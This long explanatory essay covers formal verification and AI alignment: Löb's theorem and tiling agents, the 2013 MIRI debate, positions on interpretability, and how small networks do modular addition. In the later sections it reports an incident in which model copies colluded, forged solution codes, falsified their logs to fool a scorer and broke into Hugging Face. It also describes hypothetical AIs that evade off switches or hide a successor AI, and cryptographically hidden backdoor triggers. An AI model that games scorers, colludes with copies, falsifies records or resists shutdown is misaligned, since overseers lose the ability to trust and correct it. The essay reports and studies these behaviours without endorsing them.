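All these results concern the worst case. Großmann grants that they don't imply every restricted system is hard to verify, but he considers worst-case analysis appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee. Yao defends it more forcefully, arguing that a highly capable AI system that pursues the wrong goal will search for the edge cases that let it succeed, so good average behaviour gives little assurance.

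That is a strong argument for considering every *input* a system might receive, but the hardness theorems are about every *program* a verifier might receive. seL4's proof covers worst-case inputs, since it holds even if every program running on the kernel is malicious, but it didn't need a method that works for all kernels. The demand for guarantees under hostile conditions is a reason to want a proof, and doesn't show that a proof of a well-chosen system is impossible.

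The main reply to undecidability arguments in general is that if they ruled out trustworthy AI, they would also rule out trustworthy calculators. By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it adds correctly. Calculators still work because their designers only had to find one program that adds and understand why it does. They could ignore all the programs whose behaviour nobody can predict.

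Some programmers also conclude from this that design, implementation and verification have to proceed together, and that nobody should expect to verify a large, opaque program once it is finished. seL4 fits this advice well, because its design kept changing to meet the demands of the proof. But the advice comes from experience of software projects, not from Rice's theorem, and it has exceptions. People understood Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor about two thousand years before there was a computer to run it on, and Katz and colleagues verified neural networks that had already been trained.

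People also disagree about how much designers can learn before building a system. One view is that theory alone misses some faults, which people discover by building systems and watching them go wrong. In 2018, for example, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs on many common processors read secrets through tiny differences in timing. Proofs about a program's output did not cover timing, much as Bentley's proof did not cover 32-bit sums. The objection is that people can learn this way only if they survive the failures. If the first serious fault in a very capable AI could be catastrophic, its designers would have to get some things right beforehand, however slow that is. The two positions are partly compatible, since people can learn from systems too weak to do much harm, provided that the lessons still apply to stronger ones.

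The reply only partly applies to trained networks. Their designers choose a structure, some data and a training procedure, and training then produces the program, so nobody chose it for being easy to prove things about. But it isn't an arbitrary program either. Each step has a fixed amount of computation and a regular structure, so we can infer little from the hardness theorems about how difficult a typical network is to verify. The problem is worse if someone hostile helped make the network. Yao describes a policy with a hidden trigger protected by cryptography, and finding the trigger would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. When an opponent can choose the program, worst-case results become relevant again, and the safe response is to reject any program that arrives without a proof.

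For today's language models, though, the difficulty starts with stating what to prove. Katz and colleagues could specify in numbers which outputs would be wrong, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless chatbot. Großmann's broader case rests largely on this difficulty, because human values conflict and change, and because a guarantee about behaviour in the world depends on a model of the world. These problems seem a better reason to doubt such guarantees than undecidability.

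### Small errors, many times over

A different limit appears when a program, rather than a person, chooses the program, for example when an AI system rewrites its own code or designs its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wanted such changes to come with proofs because even a small chance of error in each change accumulates over many changes.

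Suppose each change has a 1% chance of corrupting the system's goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals remain uncorrupted after two changes is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. After 500 changes, it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

| Chance of error per change | Chance of no error in 500 changes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 95% |

To have a 99% chance of surviving 500 changes, the system would need an error rate of about 1 in 50,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 150,000 trials with no failures. The same arithmetic applies to systems that never change but act very often. Yao calculates that a system making a thousand decisions a second, with one catastrophic error per billion, would fail about every 11.6 days.

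Proofs behave differently because they share their assumptions, so the risk of error doesn't accumulate with each change. If the axioms are true and the checker is sound, all 500 proofs are right. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw in the axioms or the checker, the chance of getting through all 500 changes without an error is still about 99%. Proof is therefore worth having here even if it isn't infallible.

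The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant and that nobody repairs the errors. If each new version halved the risk, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the chance of avoiding any error would stay at about 98% however long the series went on, but nothing guarantees such an improvement. A proof that each version keeps the same goal also doesn't help if the original goal was wrong, because all 500 versions will then keep that wrong goal.

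### Löb's theorem

Suppose a controller for the warehouse robot takes an action only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. T is a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The controller could install a successor that follows the same rule in the same theory but finds proofs faster. Before installing it, the controller must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

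The controller knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. It still has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". To a person who trusts T, this is hardly a step at all. **Löb's theorem** blocks it. For any statement X,

> if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T already proves X.

The proof uses self-reference, as Turing's did. Logicians can construct an arithmetic sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then X". The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves X, then X".

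1. Suppose that T proves S. Then, by the meaning of S, T proves "if T proves S, then X".
2. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can represent, so T also proves "T proves S".
3. Together, these give a proof of X in T.
4. T can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves X".
5. By assumption, T proves "if T proves X, then X". Combined with step 4, this gives "if T proves S, then X".
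6. But that is what S amounts to. T has therefore proved S, this time without supposing anything, and so it also proves "T proves S".
7. Steps 5 and 6 together give X.

Let X be the statement that 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove this conditional, which amounts to the claim that T is consistent. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published this result, his second incompleteness theorem, in 1931.

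For the controller, this means that T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. To approve its successor, the controller would have to find in advance every safety proof the successor might find, which would leave little point in having a successor. Researchers call this the **Löbian obstacle**.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the trouble with robots that prove theorems also arises in the standard logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use to model knowledge and belief. Once sentences can refer to themselves, the usual assumptions make those logics inconsistent. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction.

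### Weaker successors and stronger judges

A theory can be used to justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₁ be a theory T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A controller that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because T₁ lets it infer that whatever the successor proves is true. But that successor cannot approve another that reasons in T₀. A controller that starts with T₅₀₀ can pass on control 500 times, each time to a successor with a slightly weaker theory, before the sequence ends at T₀.

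Designers can avoid this loss by moving up to stronger theories, using T₅₀₁ to verify T₅₀₀ and T₅₀₂ to verify T₅₀₁. But at some point people have to accept a theory because they understand it, without a proof from a stronger one.

This resembles Kernighan's remark, because it gives a precise sense in which a judge must be more capable than what it judges. The extra strength can be as little as one added axiom, and only blanket approval requires it. Checking a particular proof takes far less ability than finding it. The controller could therefore let its successor propose actions and check the proof for each one itself. It would then never have to trust the successor's reasoning as a whole, but it would have to stay in charge permanently.

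Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests, roughly, a second agent that may think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This seems a sensible precaution and resembles Simplex's rule that the complex controller must not be able to disable the monitor. However, the machine then cannot improve the protected part or fix any faults in it.

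### HOL Light checks a version of itself

This limit affects proof checkers in practice. HOL Light is a proof system that accepts a theorem only if a core of about 400 lines of code has constructed it. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, John Harrison (2006) set out to verify that core using HOL Light itself, because it was the system he knew best. Gödel's theorem ruled out a direct proof, since HOL Light's logic would be inconsistent if it could prove its own consistency.

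Harrison instead proved two related results, in which a stronger logic proves a weaker one consistent. For the first, he removed HOL Light's axiom of infinity, which guarantees that there are infinitely many objects. Without it, every type of object in the logic can be finite, and all of them together fit inside one infinite set. The full logic has such a set, so it can prove the reduced logic consistent. For the second, he kept the axiom of infinity and added a new one, which provides a collection of sets larger than any the original logic can prove to exist. The strengthened logic can then prove the original one consistent.

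Harrison explains why these results help, even though neither is quite what a sceptic would want. Almost all the bugs found in the code of HOL systems had involved renaming variables. For example, the statement "for every number *x*, some number *y* is larger than *x*" is true, but a buggy program that replaces *x* with *y* gets "some number *y* is larger than *y*", which is false. A bug like this leads to a contradiction whether or not the logic includes the axiom of infinity. The proof for the reduced logic therefore covers the sort of mistake programmers make, though it doesn't settle whether the axiom of infinity is safe.

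A bug in HOL Light could still have let through a false proof that HOL Light is sound. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would show up in this proof. Another system, Isabelle, can recheck HOL Light's proofs and is unlikely to have the same bug because its internal design is different. Harrison verified a detailed model of the code rather than the code itself, and he left out the rules for introducing new definitions. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later added those rules and verified a working implementation.

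Harrison's approach suits a debugger, who can use it to identify what is likely to be wrong and look for a proof that would expose it. A designer who can accept some unproved axioms gets most of the benefit. Yudkowsky's self-modifying agent has a harder task because it must approve a successor with the full strength of its own theory, and the successor must then do the same.

### Agents that approve their own kind

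In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a paper that turned this into a formal problem. They called an agent a **tiling agent** if it will approve successors that make decisions the same way it does, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The *Tiling Agents* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, frames the question as how an original agent can trust the agents it generates to keep goals similar to its own.

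Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the Löbian obstacle in their simplified setting. They extended their account to worlds that are partly unknown but follow fixed rules, and only very crudely to agents that reason with probabilities. They left open how such agents should decide on changes to themselves.

Nobody claimed that a realistic AI would search for proofs in this way. Yudkowsky defended the approach by comparing it with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is not enough to build a program that beats grandmasters, but someone who lacked even that knowledge would be confused about the game. The comparison is fair if the obstacle arises for self-trust in general, and less fair if it comes only from insisting on proof. The obstacle doesn't depend on assuming unlimited resources, though, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for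 systems with limited time and memory.

Using probabilities is one way to relax the insistence on proof. Steps 1 to 3 of Löb's argument combine two certainties to get a third. This fails if "T proves" becomes "the agent is at least 99% sure", because someone who is 99% sure of A, and 99% sure that A implies B, may be only 98% sure of B. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but adds that he didn't go on to show that such agents do tile.

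In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it can determine those probabilities only to any desired precision, not exactly. Take the sentence "this sentence has a probability below one half". If the system gave it a probability below one half, the system could establish that the sentence was true and should give it 1. If the system gave it more than one half, it could establish that the sentence was false and should give it 0. The system therefore gives it exactly one half, and avoids the paradox because it can't determine whether that probability is slightly above or below one half. The proof showed that a suitable assignment exists but gave no practical way to compute it.

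Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, does have an algorithm, though it is far too slow to use. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds more proofs. In the long run, if it finds that it will eventually give a statement a probability of 90%, it moves towards 90% now. This is much more like a person's trust in their own future thinking than a formal proof is. It has still been difficult to use logical induction to build agents that approve their successors, and one of the posts LessWrong lists on the subject is titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

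Löb's theorem can sometimes help an agent. Suppose that two programs must each choose whether to cooperate, and each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If T proves X, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so X will be true. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, T proves X, and both programs cooperate. The self-trust is legitimate here because a proof of X would make X true. A proof that an action is safe doesn't usually make it safe, so the robot cannot use the same argument.

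Work on tiling continues on a small scale. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) gets a basic tiling result by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly. Demski and colleagues sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They focus on agents that choose a policy in advance rather than deciding afresh after each observation.

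All of this concerns idealised agents whose goals and rules of reasoning somebody has written down. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that the obstacle might not matter for AI in practice. To apply this work to a trained network, researchers would first have to find out what the network's goals and rules of reasoning are, if it has any that a person could write down.

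## The 2013 dispute over whether an AI must be understood before it is built

The research on tiling agents was part of a larger bet that people should work out how a safe AI would reason before anyone builds one. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, defended this bet to three sceptics. They were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky, co-head of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. MIRI (2014) published an edited and partly paraphrased transcript of the conversation.

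### Ten thousand good results

Yudkowsky accepted statistical reasoning in general. He said that if 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel all succeeded, he would trust that the next one had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives 1 in 1,002.) But the next draw has to come from the same barrel. He thought that running an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world broke this condition, and that making the AI far more capable would break it again.

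His example was an AI whose goal is to produce smiles, although its programmers think its goal is happiness. The AI passes every test as long as making people happy is its only way to get smiles. Once it becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them.

Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought its model of the world was brittle. Making people smile would require knowing a great deal about them, so they doubted that the AI could mistake a smile for happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI knew the difference and had pursued the same goal throughout, and that the programmers had misunderstood it. He said he feared "programmer understanding of the AI" failures, not failures in the AI's own picture of the world.

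He treated the two differently because an AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions and either correct itself or stop working, but nothing corrects a wrong goal in the same way. An AI that is very good at producing smiles gets no sign that somebody wanted something else. Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs would fail visibly first, since being safe and working at all are probably correlated. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe.

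The weather program had a milder version of this fault, since the unwanted 999 appeared only after the sensor broke. But anybody could read that program's rule, whereas the programmers in Yudkowsky's example had only a record of past behaviour, which fit both goals equally well.

### The ideal theorem-prover

Amodei suggested that the AI could explain its plans step by step, and people could tell it which steps made sense. Yudkowsky could imagine using such a design, but only as a cautious approximation to something its designers already understood. Otherwise, he said, building it would be like building a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work with unlimited computing power.

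The ideal prover is easy to describe.

1. List every string of symbols, shortest first.
2. Run a proof checker on each string.
3. Stop at the first string that is a valid proof of the theorem.

If a proof exists, this procedure finds it. It is impractical, since an alphabet of 60 symbols gives about 10^178 strings of length 100, but it defines what a practical prover approximates. A prover that tries promising steps first may miss a proof, but it never accepts a false one as long as it keeps step 2. A designer who had never thought of the ideal procedure, and just adjusted a program until it gave the right answers on familiar theorems, couldn't tell a sound shortcut from one that had happened to work so far.

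The analogy has a gap because nobody had an equivalent of step 2 for an AI's goals. Yudkowsky imagined a rule by which the AI would learn what people value. He guessed that 10% of the work would be getting the rule right and 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the rule survived when the AI modified itself. Steinhardt found the rule a much more exciting problem than the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky valued mainly because it was precise enough for other people to work on.

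Yudkowsky and Steinhardt's long exchange about an off switch shows how differently they saw the problem. Yudkowsky wanted an agent that would let people shut it down even though this would stop it from reaching its goal. Steinhardt proposed a program that reads an input every thousand instructions or so and halts if the input is 1, an ordinary invariant that one could hope to prove. Yudkowsky answered that this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it. An agent stacking red blocks as high as possible could build another machine without the check, or cover the button with its hand. Steinhardt agreed that the harder version was a real problem but thought several others had to come first.

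Yudkowsky wanted rigour in the parts that choose actions or rewrite the system, but he did not ask for an understanding of every part. He would accept a proof from any source if a reliable checker accepted it and the source could not break out and damage the rest of the system. When Amodei asked about a statistically trained vision system whose inner workings nobody could follow, Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one if the learning algorithm itself was well understood. He and Amodei therefore disagreed less about individual modules than it sounded.

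### Three reasons to start building

Steinhardt thought the need for a separate theory was exaggerated, because the world changes all the time. He argued that a system relying on surface regularities would break long before it became dangerous, so one that reached human level would already have learned to cope with change. He also disputed Yudkowsky's history of the field, in which researchers first find something that works and only later try to understand it. Steinhardt saw the two as "interleaved", because people have to debug what they build, and debugging forces them to make it at least partly transparent. Yudkowsky replied that the main pressure was still towards performance, and that transparency got only as much attention as debugging required, which Steinhardt agreed was the problem.

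The 2013 dispute was more about engineering than about whether AI could be dangerous. In a conversation the following January, Steinhardt said he would present AI safety to other researchers as a matter of avoiding "unacceptable software errors" in systems that people increasingly rely on (notes published by MIRI, 2014).

Amodei thought nearly everything depended on how hard it is to see what an AI is doing. Yudkowsky described an AI that designs a protein factory to cure malaria and includes in the plans a small second AI, labelled "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". Amodei thought people would catch this by asking for the system's forecasts, because the future with the second AI would differ from the future without it. Yudkowsky said they would, unless somebody had stopped the system from looking more than a year ahead because that seemed safer. But he conceded that if his problem turned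 out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this the "linchpin point". Karnofsky was also unsure how much effort developers would put into transparency if nobody made them.

Karnofsky thought MIRI had almost no chance of solving the problem with the tools of 2013, and that the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky answered that better tools might arrive too late to be useful, and that an AI capable of helping might not be safe to use.

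Karnofsky had held this view since at least 2011, when he debated it by phone and then for weeks by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn compared MIRI's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky said that working on it so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He argued that anyone seeking knowledge that will be useful only in the distant future is probably wasting their time, because somebody will first build a tool that produces it far more efficiently. Amodei, who joined the call, wondered whether there was a bomb at all, and whether the steps people associated with defusing it might set it off.

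### After trained networks won

Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks. When he said in 2013 that they had "lost, right?", Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky believed that researchers had come to prefer methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, but the greatest advances came from very large trained networks whose internals nobody could read. He has since acknowledged that this approach went further with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, than he had expected.

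Another of his forecasts from the same conversation was much more accurate. He said that if an algorithm works and its internals are hard to make transparent, people will give up on transparency and use it anyway. This fairly describes how companies came to deploy language models. His mistake about the technology also makes the worry harder to dismiss. He had been willing to accept opaque vision modules because he assumed that the parts that choose actions would be separate and legible, but in a large language model the same trained weights handle both perception and the choice of actions.

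The theorem-prover analogy was wrong about what people can build without a theory. AI models now write proofs for seL4 and much else, though their developers cannot explain in any detail how the models find them. But those provers are trustworthy because a proof checker, step 2 of the ideal, examines everything they produce. Most of what people ask of a chatbot cannot be checked this way, so the analogy still partly holds there.

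Steinhardt was right that people learn about systems by fixing them, but he could not easily have foreseen that training lets developers fix a behaviour without learning much. They can penalise an unwanted answer until it stops appearing and never find out what produced it, which removes the symptom without debugging the system. So the pressure to debug, which Steinhardt expected to bring transparency, has been weaker than he hoped.

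Researchers can now experiment on real models, and models do some of the research, largely as Karnofsky predicted. Tallinn was also partly right to expect a long, iterative project in which developers would use early AIs as programmers. But Karnofsky had also written in 2011 that building an AI able to write better AIs would probably require people to understand and formalise general intelligence first. He pointed to chess, where people had worked out the winning algorithm themselves. Developers can now train networks without that understanding, which removes one reason to expect it to arrive in time. Karnofsky had also expected the first very capable AI to resemble Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He thought people would let such a system act only once they were very confident it was safe, but companies have not waited that long.

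Karnofsky's later position is between the two camps. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, he calls the risk of misaligned AI serious. But he rejects the argument that because nobody has yet worked out how to align an AI, people are doomed if a transformative one comes soon. MIRI also shifted its focus, from technical research towards policy and outreach, as described in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

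### How much understanding is enough

People who share Yudkowsky's view sometimes state it as the **understandability principle**, which says that the better you understand what is going on inside an AI, the more likely you are to succeed in aligning it. They admit that this is so broad that it may be little more than an applause line. The principle sets no threshold for when to stop studying a system and start using it. Kernighan's argument at least gives a condition, 2*d* ≤ *A*, that a designer can fail to meet.

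Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, set a demanding threshold for understanding in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He writes that AI used to be a science whose practitioners wanted a theory of minds, but that most practitioners, except those who study the internals of networks, now build enormous networks without trying to understand them. He says researchers would show real understanding by writing by hand small programs that do things only trained networks could do before, and by identifying strange failures before anybody observes them. This test is useful because a researcher can fail it. Programmers could similarly use the theory of binary search to predict that `low = mid` would hang.

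Soares sees three obstacles.

- Whatever helps people aim an AI will also help them make it more powerful, and probably sooner, because anyone who untangles a messy system finds ways to speed it up.
- Without a mature theory, regulators cannot tell real solutions from fake ones. One company will point out how rarely its model says bad words, another that its model seems submissive, and officials will have no basis for choosing.
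- A theory must eventually work on the first attempt that matters. A town could make Bob its mock dictator for a month, but his good behaviour while the neighbours can still beat him up reveals little about what he would do with an army.

On the third point, Soares also uses Newton's mechanics as an example. It made very accurate predictions for centuries but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

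Because of the first obstacle, research may not increase conceptual margin. Suppose a team's ability is 100 and its system has a difficulty of 80, when the safe limit is 50. A year of study raises the team's ability to 120 and the safe limit to 60. If the team then builds a system of difficulty 100, it exceeds the safe limit by 40 instead of 30. Better understanding produces margin only if people don't use all of it to build more difficult systems. Soares draws roughly this conclusion, and would prefer the world to stop and find another route.

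One reader replied with the history of flight. The Wright brothers built better and better gliders before they had solved steering in theory. They found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own data. Once a glider flew well enough, they solved steering quickly. This is a good counterexample to the view that theory must come first, although a failed AI could endanger people in other countries and a glider crash doesn't.

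Yudkowsky and Soares kept their position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online *Resources for Chapter 2* describe modern AI as "Grown, Not Crafted." According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they complain that the field has succeeded without explaining how intelligence works.

### Many imperfect layers

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks developers need much less understanding. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows On Theory, January 2025), he argues that no single "magic" insight will make AI safe, and that developers need defence in depth, meaning many imperfect protections at every stage from training to monitoring. He considers interpretability neither sufficient nor necessary. People already use specifications, regulations and contracts to control corporations and large software systems they don't fully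 understand.

Barak suspects that the algorithms inside a network are messy, so any explanation simple enough for a person to follow will be wrong too often. If an explanation of a mechanism holds in 99% of cases and safety requires 99.999%, it is not reliable enough to use for controlling the network. It could still be useful for diagnosis, such as finding out whether one training method produces more deception than another. He says he may be wrong about all this, and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI follow a specification as reliably as he would like.

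The case for layers of checks is partly arithmetic. If three checks each miss one dangerous action in ten, and they miss independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if every action that gets past one check also gets past the others, one in ten still gets through. Developers therefore need to know why each check fails. This requires some understanding, though much less than a theory of minds, and they can't get it by counting past successes when the system they are checking keeps changing.

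Barak expects making AI safe to require deliberate effort. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but it took 50 years for the death rate per kilometre travelled to fall by a factor of about 100. He writes that AI developers won't have 50 years and that they have no single measure of success comparable to a safe landing.

### Aircraft and demons

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker finds the comparison with aviation more encouraging. In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), he criticises AI 2040, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI to study alignment before going further. He thinks there is no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators require inspections, and engineers then deal with the next fault. He expects alignment to go the same way and considers theorising in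 advance futile because "You can't align code that hasn't been written." As evidence, he cites early discussions on LessWrong, whose participants identified the basic problem but imagined a hand-written program instead of a trained network.

He has a point about the history, as Yudkowsky's 2013 remarks confirm. But a reader objected in a comment on the post that AI 2040 doesn't propose relying on theory alone. Its researchers would study very capable systems that already exist, which is close to what Karnofsky wanted.

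Decker's example is also evidence against his position. Prescribing inspections for metal fatigue required discovering that it had caused the crash and knowing how cracks grow in metal under repeated stress. In Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, an air-safety researcher describes investigators who tried to recreate every accident and find its root causes before anyone introduced new safety measures. Aviation, a model of patient debugging, may lack a single theory of crashes, but its engineers have many good theories one level above the aircraft.

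He adds that people need not understand an AI's inner workings, just as programmers need not read machine code. Programmers can ignore machine code because they have the source code and a compiler they can usually trust to translate it. A trained network has no source code in that sense, so anyone who ignores its weights has only its behaviour to study.

Scott Alexander answered Decker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by asking whether the plan would work on Decker himself. He imagines Decker enslaved by slow, dim demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. Decker soon stops doing either. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength, confident that beatings will correct any new problem as it arises. Their plan is flawed because he obeyed only because they were stronger than he was. This is the same argument as the one about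 the two barrels, but it also considers the subject's motives.

The parable assumes that the slave wants to be free, but the two sides dispute whether an AI would have any comparable motive. As evidence that an AI can be more like a person than an aircraft, Alexander cites an investigation by the evaluator METR into an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on 898 hacking problems, some of which were impossible because of errors in the test. About 1,200 copies of the models, which were supposed to work separately, set up a shared message board. Some found a way to forge the codes meant to prove a solution. When others warned that the scorer might detect this, the copies looked for ways to alter their own records, and METR found 96 with falsified logs. Several hundred then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the scorer's source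 code. They broke in but apparently found nothing useful.

This looks much like Yudkowsky's example of the smiles. When a problem is solvable, a model can get a high score by solving it, so the results don't show whether training has taught it to pursue the solution or the score. The difference shows when the problem is impossible, because the model can still pursue a high score without a solution. The incident also exposes a weakness in the comparison with metal fatigue, because a crack doesn't falsify the inspector's records. It is weaker evidence for a revolt like the one in the parable, since the agents tried to deceive the scorer but took few steps to hide from people.

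Alexander acknowledges in a footnote that bad habits from this sort of training don't seem to spread immediately to very different situations, and that companies appear committed to removing impossible problems from their tests. Removing them would be a sensible patch of the kind Decker recommends. But if a model then stopped cheating on the repaired test, nobody could tell from its scores whether it had changed or just had no occasion to cheat.

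## Reverse-engineering trained networks, from small to large

A model's scores may not reveal why it behaves as it does, but its developers can also inspect every number that determines its behaviour, change any of them, and see what happens. **Interpretability** researchers try to explain from those numbers what computations a trained network performs. They have done this in detail for some very small networks, but only in fragments for large ones.

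### What the designer writes

Suppose somebody wants to train a network to find the day's highest temperature instead of writing the rule themselves. They choose an architecture, which fixes how many nodes the network has and how they connect. They collect examples, which are lists of readings with the right answers. They choose an objective, a formula that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Then they write a training procedure, which is roughly this:

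```
weights = random numbers
repeat many times:
    answers = network(weights, examples)
    error = objective(answers, right answers)
    change each weight slightly to reduce the error
```

The programmer may understand every line of this program, but none of the lines is a rule for finding the highest reading. With different examples, the same program would train a network to find the lowest. The finished network's weights contain whatever rule it follows. If the network fails in January, there is no line like `best = 0` to correct. The cause may be training examples that all came from July, a poor objective, or the way thousands of weights combine. Two runs that start from different random numbers can end with quite different weights, even if both networks perform equally well.

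### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that one small network follows. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the sceptics in the 2013 dispute, was a co-author. The network adds whole numbers modulo 113. Totals wrap around to 0 at 113, as hours do at 12, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network is a one-layer **transformer**, the type of network behind today's language models, and has about 226,000 weights.

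The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gave the right answers for those pairs but failed on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. The network had learned a general method, but the training program didn't show what that method was.

The method turned out to be trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. For 70 + 60, it works like this:

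1. Each number becomes an angle. At one of the network's step sizes, counting up by one moves 14/113 of the way round the circle. Seventy steps make eight full turns and end 76/113 of the way round, while 60 steps end at 49/113. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.47 and −0.88 for 70, and −0.91 and 0.41 for 60.
2. The network adds the angles using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79, the cosine of 12/113 of a turn. A similar identity gives the sine.
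3. For every possible answer from 0 to 112, the network computes the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The answer 17 is also at 12/113 of a turn, so it scores 1, the maximum.
4. The network does the same at four other step sizes and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

One step size would not be enough. Eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113, almost a full turn, so 25 lands almost on top of 17. The other step sizes separate them. The table shows the scores of three possible answers. It gives every step size equal weight, which slightly simplifies the real network.

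| Answer | 14/113 | 35/113 | 41/113 | 42/113 | 52/113 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by interfering with the network. Of the 512 nodes in its main layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single step size. Replacing those nodes' values with the formula's raised the network's error by only 3% and did not change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five step sizes from the output greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the unexplained rest seems to have been slightly harmful.

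The explanation also let the researchers go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much of the performance came from the five step sizes. The circular method had grown steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the scores on both old and new pairs barely moved. Someone watching only the scores would have seen almost no change for thousands of passes, then a sudden jump. The researchers still could not predict when such a jump would come.

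### One algorithm or two

Later work complicated this account. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock, and reports that networks with a very similar structure tend to use another method, the Pizza. Some run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The average is the midpoint of the straight line between them. It lies in the direction halfway between the two angles, so doubling its angle gives the sum. But the further apart the points are, the closer the midpoint is to the centre and the weaker the signal. At a step size of 14/113, 70 and 60 are about 86 degrees apart, and their midpoint is 73% of the way from the centre to the circle. 70 and 66 are almost opposite each other, and their midpoint is only about 1% of the way out, so a Pizza network has to rely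 on its other step sizes for that pair. A Clock network doesn't have this weakness, so a debugger would look for errors in different places depending on which explanation applies.

Researchers first found evidence for the doubling step by running the relevant layer on every possible input and seeing that it doubled the angles, but this test didn't explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the layer's nodes together carry out a numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many slices.

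*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In the table, a step size of 14/113 narrows the answer to numbers about eight apart, such as 17 and 25. Each of the other step sizes narrows it to a different set, and only one number is in every set.

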